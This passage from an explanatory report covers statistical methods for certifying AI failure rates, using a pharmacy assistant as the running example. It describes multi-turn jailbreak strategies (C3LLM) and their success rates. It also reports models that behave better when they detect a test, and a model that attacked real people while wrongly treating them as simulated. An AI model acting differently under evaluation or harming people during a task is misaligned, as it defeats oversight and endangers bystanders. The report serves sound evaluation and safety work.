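The overall failure rate p weights each input by how often it occurs in use. An *adaptive adversary*, who chooses each input based on earlier outputs, ignores those weights. After enough searching, the adversary can cause failures at a rate close to the highest q(x) among the inputs they can send.

A bound on the average failure rate p hardly limits the maximum failure rate on a single input. If input x makes up a share π(x) of use, its failure rate q(x) can be at most p/π(x), because π(x)·q(x) is one of the terms that add up to p. If the pharmacy's assistant meets its limit of 1 in 10,000, it gives dangerous advice at most 1% of the time on a query that makes up 1% of the traffic. On a query that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the traffic or less, it could fail every time. The acceptance test would probably miss a very rare query. A message that only one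 customer in a billion would send has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing among 78,000 random queries.

An adversary can also submit the same input repeatedly. If q(x) = 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in 100 independent attempts, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. A program that sends one message a second makes 10,000 attempts in under three hours.

An attacker with a better input needs far fewer attempts. One of Angell and colleagues' requests had a 19% chance of a harmful reply after a rewording that was not designed as an attack. At that rate, ten attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. If the pharmacy allowed each customer 20 queries a day, someone repeating a query with q(x) = 10⁻⁴ would succeed on 0.2% of days, but someone repeating the 19% query would succeed on 98.5% of them. An attacker with 500 accounts could still make 10,000 attempts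 a day.

### When thousands of customers ask the same question

Inputs can also cluster without an adversary, for instance when a question goes viral. If each query on its own still follows the operational profile, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the failures arrive together.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is exactly at its limit and writes an average of ten dangerous drafts a day, half of them in response to viral questions. One day in 100, a popular video about a home remedy leads 10,000 customers to ask the same question, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies to them. It writes about 505 dangerous drafts that day and about five on each of the other 99, which still averages ten a day. If failures were independent, even 30 dangerous drafts in a day would be extremely unlikely.

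This pattern also makes the acceptance test unreliable. Four weeks of logs have a 75% chance of containing no viral day. In that case, the failure rate on the logged queries is about 5 in 100,000, half the true rate, and the assistant passes the test of 78,000 drafts about 45% of the time. If the logs include one viral day, the rate is about 23 in 100,000, and the assistant almost never passes. The 95% confidence level accounts for chance in which queries are drawn from the logs, but not in which four weeks the logs cover. To account for both, the company would need logs from many separate periods, and it would have to judge how much evidence it had by counting viral events instead of queries (the design effect on a larger scale).

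Human checks can also fail together. The pharmacy's staff catch 99 of every 100 dangerous drafts, so if their oversights are independent, about five of the 500 dangerous drafts on a viral day reach customers. But if the staff all believe the same myth about the remedy, they may approve all 500. If there is a 1% chance of this on any viral day, and the staff catch every dangerous draft otherwise, the expected number is still five, but most viral days pass without harm and about one in a hundred sends 500 dangerous replies to customers. A company that cares about the difference needs a second limit, on the number of failures in its worst day, because a limit on the average does not cap that number.

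AI agents that reuse one another's text can produce the same pattern. If one agent saves a wrong instruction in a shared file and 50 others copy it, all of them may fail at once. The average failure rate, p, stays the same only if copying doesn't change the mix of inputs. If wrong instructions spread more readily than right ones, agents will meet more faulty text than they did in the test, and p will rise as well.

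### Dependence within conversations and tasks

Each step in a long conversation or agent task influences the next, so testers can't work out the failure rate of a whole task from tests of single steps.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps per task and fails on 1 in 10,000 steps when it starts afresh. If the steps were independent, about 2% of tasks would fail. Now suppose each step also has a 1% chance of a harmless slip, such as a misread file name, which stays in the agent's record and raises the failure probability of every later step to 1%. About 60% of tasks would then fail, but testing single steps from a fresh start would not detect the increase.

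Counting each whole task as one trial solves this problem only if the test tasks are about as long as those in actual use. An error at step 10 can affect more later steps in a 200-step task than in a 20-step one.

Logged conversations are also hard to reuse as tests, because customers respond to what they read. If version 3.2 of a chatbot asks a question where version 3.1 gave an answer, the customer's next message in the old log no longer fits. A tester can replay logged opening messages but needs real or simulated users for the rest of the conversation, and the distribution of simulated users' messages may differ from that of real users.

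### C3LLM and a stated distribution of attacks

One response to attackers is to write down how they choose their messages and bound the failure rate for that choice. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, do this for conversations of several turns. Their method, C3LLM, resembles the Lumos example described earlier:

1. Take a harmful goal from a public safety benchmark. The main experiments used 28 goals concerning chemical and biological harm and 40 concerning cybercrime.
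2. Have language models write questions that are related to the goal but less harmful, and keep 100.
3. Link any two questions whose meanings are similar but not nearly identical.
4. Draw a sequence of questions with a *Markov process*, a random procedure in which the next step depends only on the current state. Here the state is the current question and the set of questions already used, so that none comes up twice.
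5. Put the questions to the model, and count the conversation as one failure if the judge, GPT-4o, finds the harmful information in any reply.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 50 conversations, and calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability.

The researchers compared four distributions. The first draws questions at random and adds a known attack text to about a fifth of them. The second follows links between questions, and the third does the same but must end close to the harmful goal. The fourth is adaptive: its choice of the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one. For the cybercrime goals, the median lower and upper bounds, in per cent, were:

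| Model | Random questions | Linked questions | Linked, harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
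| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |

The researchers conclude that adapting to refusals can make attacks on the safer models substantially more successful. This is true compared with asking random questions, but a fixed strategy with a harmful ending did about as well as adapting. For gpt-oss-120b on cybercrime, the bounds for the adaptive and fixed strategies differ by the equivalent of half a conversation in 50. On chemical and biological goals, the same model's bounds were 10.1–33.7% for the adaptive strategy and 7.2–29.1% for the best fixed strategy, a difference of about two conversations in 50.

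C3LLM's adaptive strategy can only pick from the 100 questions written in advance, reacts only to refusals, and starts over in every conversation. A person who reads each reply and writes a new question has far more information and far more possible questions, so C3LLM's results don't show that adaptation is nearly useless to an attacker.

To compare the certified bounds with fixed tests, the researchers also sent each model all 100 questions singly, and then as 20 fixed conversations of five questions each. Six models, 68 goals and four distributions gave 1,632 certified lower bounds. Of these, 1,078 were more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single questions, and 173 were more than five points above the rate for fixed conversations. The researchers call these comparisons rough, and a rate measured on 20 conversations is uncertain. Still, models often gave answers in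 a conversation that they had refused to give when asked a single question, so a test of single questions can badly underestimate the risk.

The bound applies only to the stated distribution. Choosing five different questions from a set of 100 and putting them in order gives about nine billion possible conversations. If a tester draws 50 of these at random and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.1%. About 640 million of the conversations could therefore fail every time without contradicting the result, and an attacker needs only one of them. The bound does not cover questions outside the set of 100 or allow for mistakes by the judge.

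### VALID and a bound for every input

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that gives a bound that holds for every possible input, but only for one kind of failure, replies outside the system's intended subject. An attacker might seek such replies to use a company's chatbot as free computing power, or to embarrass the company by publishing them.

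VALID adds a second, much smaller language model, the *guide*, which has learned only from texts on the intended subject. Write L(y | x) for the probability that the main model gives reply y to input x, and G(y) for the probability that the guide assigns to y. The guide never sees x. The system draws a reply from the main model and returns it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in y and k sets how strict the check is. Otherwise it discards the reply and draws another. After T unsuccessful draws, it declines to answer.

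The bound follows in three steps:

1. In a single draw, the chance that the system returns a particular reply y is L(y | x) if y passes the check, and zero if it does not.
2. Any reply that passes has L(y | x) no greater than 2^(kN) · G(y). The chance in step 1 is therefore at most 2^(kN) · G(y) in either case.
3. With up to T draws, the chance is at most T times as large, or 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The bound does not depend on the input x, so the attacker's choice of words cannot affect it. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, then with k = 5 and one draw, the system returns exactly that reply with a probability of at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. For a reply of two such tokens, the bound is much weaker, at about 1 in 1,000.

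In the medical experiment, the main model was Llama-3-8B, and the off-topic texts were answers to general questions about subjects such as geography. To bring the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic text on the list, the system had to reject 15% of good medical answers. Its score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%. Allowing more draws recovers some of the lost answers but loosens the bound slightly.

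The bound applies to each reply separately. An attacker who wants help with tax fraud will accept any wording, and if a million wordings would do, a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ on each allows a total probability of up to 1 in 10,000. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds over all off-topic texts, which is why they check a finite list. For a system that handles ten requests a second, they suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to keep replies from the list down to one a year, but this does not account for the number of texts on the list. With 1,000 texts, each bound would have to be far stricter to guarantee that total.

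VALID also can't check whether a reply is correct. The guide may not distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings, and because the question isn't part of its input, it can approve an answer that suits a different question. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The pharmacy could use VALID to stop its assistant from writing essays on tax law. But a draft with a fatal dose of a common medicine is on topic, so VALID would offer little protection against the failure the company cares about most.

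### Models that recognise tests

A tester may draw the right inputs and still get the wrong answer if the system behaves differently in a test than in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

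This figure is striking, but on its own it does not show that the test results were wrong. Suppose a model treats its situation as a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of runs in ordinary use. Suppose it fails with probability q_T when it does so and q_N when it does not. The failure rate in the test then differs from the rate in use by

(a − b) · (q_T − q_N).

The difference is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspecting a test doesn't change how often it fails. AISI's figure concerns only *a*, and probably overstates it, because a model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it.

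If both factors are large, however, the error can be serious. When a = 96%, b = 5%, q_T = 1 in 100,000 and q_N = 1 in 1,000, the measured failure rate is about 5 in 100,000, well inside the pharmacy's limit. The rate in use is about 95 in 100,000, 19 times as high. A longer test would only make the tester more confident in the lower figure.

Recent experiments show that the effect exists and that its direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

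*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the reverse at OpenAI. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one, and a false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore affect its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

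In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the model's behaviour got better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection seems fair, since the missing quantity is q_T − q_N.

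*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. During an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An estimate of the failure rate in use still needs a correction, which could be upward or downward.

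The pharmacy can avoid this problem fairly easily by running a new version silently on live queries, alongside the old one, and having pharmacists label the drafts without sending them. The assistant then receives exactly the inputs it would receive in use, so nothing in them distinguishes the test from use. An agent that sends payments or changes files can't run silently, because its later steps depend on the effects of its earlier ones, so a test has to simulate those effects. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which testers look for misbehaviour.

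### Claims that survive an attack

No number of random trials can support the claim that the pharmacy's assistant gives dangerous advice at most once in 10,000 drafts "whatever anyone types". This does not affect the company's original claim, which covers only customers with real questions. If those customers' questions lead to ten dangerous drafts a day, the most the claim allows, and attackers obtain ten more, the original claim will still be true even though the assistant produces twenty.

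Lower bounds on attack success are more reliable than upper bounds. An attacker can always copy the tester's method, so the best attack is at least as successful as the average one in the test. C3LLM's lower bound of 72% for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore good evidence against using that model where such attacks are likely, however real attackers behave. The upper bound of 7.1% for Nova Premier gives much less reassurance, because real attackers can depart from the tested distribution.

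The pharmacy could also test a claim about a specified kind of attacker. Each trial would be a campaign in which a hired tester has eight hours and 1,000 messages to obtain a dangerous draft. If 59 campaigns all fail, the pharmacy can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such campaigns succeed. The work would take 472 hours, about a third of the time the pharmacists need for the main test. The testers would have to work separately and be chosen at random from the population the claim describes, such as professional security testers with no inside knowledge. The claim would not cover more skilled attackers or techniques invented later. It would also no longer hold once an attacker published a message that worked, because everyone else could then send the same message.

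## Keeping an acceptance valid after release

The pharmacy's acceptance test covers version 3.1 of its assistant, run with fixed settings on the queries customers sent in one four-week period. A change in the version, settings or queries can raise the failure rate. Pan and colleagues say reliability evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change. They recommend recording every change and retesting whatever it affects.

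### Changes that void the result

| Change | Effect on the old result | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, standing instructions (the "system prompt") or sampling settings | Void for all queries | Repeat the full test |
| Tools or databases | Void for queries that use them | Rerun those queries |
| Filter on drafts | Void for drafts that the new filter treats differently | Put stored unfiltered drafts through the new filter and label the ones that come out differently |
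| Population of users | Still valid for the old mix of queries, but not for the new one | Test a random sample of the new queries |
| Server hardware or software, with the same weights | Doubtful, because rounding may differ | An equivalence test, if failures are common enough |

When a change affects only some queries, the old labels remain valid for the rest. Suppose the company updates database entries that 2% of queries draw on. It can rerun about 1,560 of its 78,000 test queries, have pharmacists label the new drafts in 26 hours, and keep the other labels. The original limit of three dangerous drafts then applies to the old and new labels combined. This works only if the company logged which entries each draft used, and if nobody designed the update to correct failures found in the test.

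A company that rents its model may not be told when it changes. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 had different output distributions from those of Meta's released weights. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 services for 23 days and found persistent changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

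Their method uses very short prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service. The method detects that a model has changed, but not whether its failure rate has risen. After an alarm, the pharmacy would have reason to question the provider and suspend its own claim until it had retested the assistant.

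### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two versions have the same failure rate, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be surprising if it were true. A small test seldom produces results that surprising. Suppose the old version's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the new version's is 2 in 1,000, and a tester runs each version 1,000 times. The tester will find "no significant difference" about 98% of the time, even though the failure rate has doubled.

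An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least a stated margin, and the tester needs enough evidence to reject that:

1. Before the test, choose the margin m, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Run both versions on the same inputs and calculate the difference between their failure rates.
3. Test separately whether the true difference is above −m and whether it is below +m, each at the 5% level.
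4. Call the versions equivalent only if both tests succeed. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

Statisticians call this procedure *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. A buyer who cares only whether failures have become more common needs just the test against +m. With too few runs, the interval is too wide for the versions to pass.

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used TOST on 635 rules to test whether other models were equivalent to GPT-5.2 within a margin of five percentage points. GPT-5.3-chat, with some added components, passed. The best configuration of GPT-4.1 did not, and would have needed a margin of 12 points. Each model produced only one greedy output per rule, so the results do not account for variation between runs.

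Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory or computing, performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance. Singh also compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics questions. On 17.7% of the questions, one version was right and the other wrong, but these differences almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points.

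If c is the share of questions on which exactly one version is right, Singh's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × c/m².

For a margin of two points, this gives 2,730 questions. Two equally accurate versions would then have only about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% Singh states, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. An 80% chance would take about 3,780 questions.

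At the pharmacy's failure rates, an equivalence test showing that a new version has raised the rate by less than 1 in 10,000 takes at least 30,000 drafts, as many as testing the new version directly against the limit.

### Detecting a doubling

Suppose a tester wants a 90% chance of noticing that a failure rate has risen from p₁ = 10⁻³ to p₂ = 2 × 10⁻³, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it hasn't changed. The usual formula, which Bhardwaj also uses, gives

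n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 25,650

runs of each version, or 51,300 in total. If long experience has already established the old rate, the tester needs to run only the new version, about 12,400 times, and conclude that the rate has risen if there are 19 or more failures.

Showing that the failure rate has not doubled takes a similar effort but a different rule. The tester could run the new version 12,800 times and accept it if it fails at most 17 times. A version with the doubled rate would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with the old rate would pass about 90% of the time.

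Comparing the versions input by input can reduce the testing needed. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) count only the inputs on which exactly one of two models fails. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that fails on any of these inputs. Their test could detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3% on ordinary benchmarks.

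Suppose the failure rate doubles because the new version fails on every input the old one failed on and on as many others. All the disagreements then go against the new version. Five are enough to conclude that it is worse, because if the two versions were equally reliable, five disagreements would all go against the new one only 3.1% of the time. Testing about 8,000 inputs gives a 90% chance of seeing at least five. Pairing does not help if both versions fail at random on any input, as the uniform system does.

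### AgentAssay

AgentAssay, which Bhardwaj released in March 2026, is a program for checking whether an AI agent has become worse after a change. It calculates a confidence interval for the agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise marked "inconclusive". With a required rate of 85%, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and passes after 200. Developers can set the program to release an agent that passes, block one that fails, and send inconclusive cases to a person.

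The rule for comparing two versions is weaker. A new version passes if its success rate is not significantly lower than the old version's and there were enough runs to detect a drop of a chosen size 90% of the time. It fails only if the observed drop is both significant and at least that size. When the true drop is exactly that size, the observed drop is smaller about half the time. The program would therefore fail the worse version in about 50% of tests, return an inconclusive result in 40%, and pass it in 10%. According to Bhardwaj's theorem, it would fail the worse version in at least 90%.

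AgentAssay reduces the number of runs needed in three main ways. First, it uses Wald's sequential test to stop early. Second, it summarises each run as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and whether it recovered from errors. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions, which can reveal a change in behaviour even if both always succeed. Third, it reuses stored records, which can replace new runs of the old version but not runs of a new version that nobody has used yet.

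The experiments involved 7,605 runs of five models on three kinds of task and cost $227. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, while a fixed test used 100. Fingerprints detected behavioural differences 86% of the time according to one table, but 79% or 80% according to the text. Pass/fail tests detected none, because every agent succeeded in every run of this comparison. Bhardwaj left tests on deliberately worsened agents for later work. The results therefore show that AgentAssay can stop early when nothing fails, but not how well it detects an agent that has started to fail more often.

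For the pharmacy, fingerprints would be a poor substitute for labels, because a draft with a fatal dose can match a correct one in length, tools used and number of steps. Bhardwaj also recommends at most 30 runs per scenario for routine checks, and even 30 successes in 30 runs leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate.

### Monitoring the assistant in service

After release, the pharmacy can keep measuring the failure rate on real queries. Before the first day of service, it adopts this rule:

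1. Each day, draw 500 of the day's 100,000 drafts at random, as the assistant wrote them. Pharmacists who did not handle those queries label them, which takes about eight hours.
2. Count the dangerous drafts in each four-week period, which covers 14,000 drafts.
3. At the third dangerous draft in a period, switch the assistant off the same day. Staff then write the replies themselves.
4. Bring back only a version that has passed a new acceptance test.

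If the true rate is 2 in 100,000, as the company expects, the rule switches off a good assistant in 0.3% of periods, or about once in 26 years. At exactly the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, it does so in 17% of periods. The table shows the average delay if the rate rises at the start of a period:

| New failure rate | Delay before withdrawal | Dangerous drafts in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 42 days | 840 |
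| 5 in 10,000 | 12 days | 610 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 days | 600 |

A sharper rise shortens the delay, but the assistant still writes about 600 dangerous drafts before the pharmacists, who read one draft in 200, find three of them. If staff catch 99% of the 600, about six reach customers. To halve that number, the company would have to double the daily sample.

The staff who check every draft can give a much faster warning if they record each dangerous draft they stop. The company could also switch the assistant off whenever they stop 20 in one day. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, staff would reach 20 in about five hours. At exactly the tolerated rate, they would reach 20 in a day about once a year by chance. If tired staff start to overlook dangerous drafts, their count falls and the assistant seems to improve, but the pharmacists' random sample protects against this.

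These calculations assume that failures are independent. Pan and colleagues analysed monthly reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode, allowing for the distance driven. The variance of the counts was about twice what independent failures would produce for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly under the uncorrected error estimate, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero once the estimate allowed for the extra variance. The pharmacy's failures also cluster when a question goes viral, so it should expect more withdrawals than the formula predicts. It should check its limits against past daily counts.

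### What failure-free service adds

The daily sample can also strengthen the original claim. At 500 drafts a day, the pharmacists label another 78,000 in 156 days. If the acceptance test had one dangerous draft and the daily sample has none, the upper bound falls from about 6 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000. The company must fix the date of this calculation in advance or use a bound that holds at every stopping time.

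Frequent updates prevent this evidence from accumulating. If the company replaces the assistant every four weeks, each version gets only 14,000 labelled drafts in service. With no failures, these support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2 in 10,000, twice the rate the company tolerates. Pooling the results of ten versions would bound only their average failure rate, and the newest version could be much worse than that.

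An absence of complaints is far weaker evidence than a clean random sample. The pharmacy sends 2.8 million replies in four weeks. If customers reported every dangerous reply, four weeks without a report would put an upper bound of about 1 in a million on the rate of dangerous replies. If they reported only one in 1,000, because most people can't recognise a wrong dose, the bound would be about 1 in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of uses. Pan and colleagues' incident reports lack that number, so they use the reports to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates.

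### What an assessor should find in the file

An outside assessor can't repeat 78,000 trials, so they must rely on the company's records. The dates in those records are especially important because they show which decisions the company made before it knew the results. Singh's audit is a useful model because Singh froze the protocol before the analysis and added later changes as dated amendments. Singh first published that four of the audited claims rested on too few test questions. Ten days later, Singh withdrew the reading of the protocol behind that figure, and the number fell to one. Readers can see both results and the reason for the change.

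The records must also cover the scoring program. In another of Singh's experiments, changing only how a program extracted the final answer from a model's text raised the measured accuracy from 23% to 57%.

| Record | What it should contain | Sign of an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The failure definition, trial, operational profile, limit, confidence level and version | Two readers can't agree whether a given draft counts as a failure |
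| Sampling plan | The source of the inputs, the number of trials and the pass rule, dated before the first run | The earliest copy of the plan is newer than the first test output |
| All runs | Every run, including abandoned and repeated ones, with reasons | Run numbers have gaps, or the provider billed for more runs than the file lists |
| Judge validation | The number and source of known failures, how many the judge missed, and its false-alarm rate | The file gives only the judge's overall accuracy |
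| Version records | Identifiers for the model, instructions, settings, tools, filters and scoring program, in the test and in service | The file gives only a product name, or the identifiers in the test logs differ from those in service |
| Stopping rule | A fixed number of trials or a sequential rule | The total is the smallest that passes with the failures seen, such as 473 trials with one failure for a 1% limit, and no earlier document mentions it |
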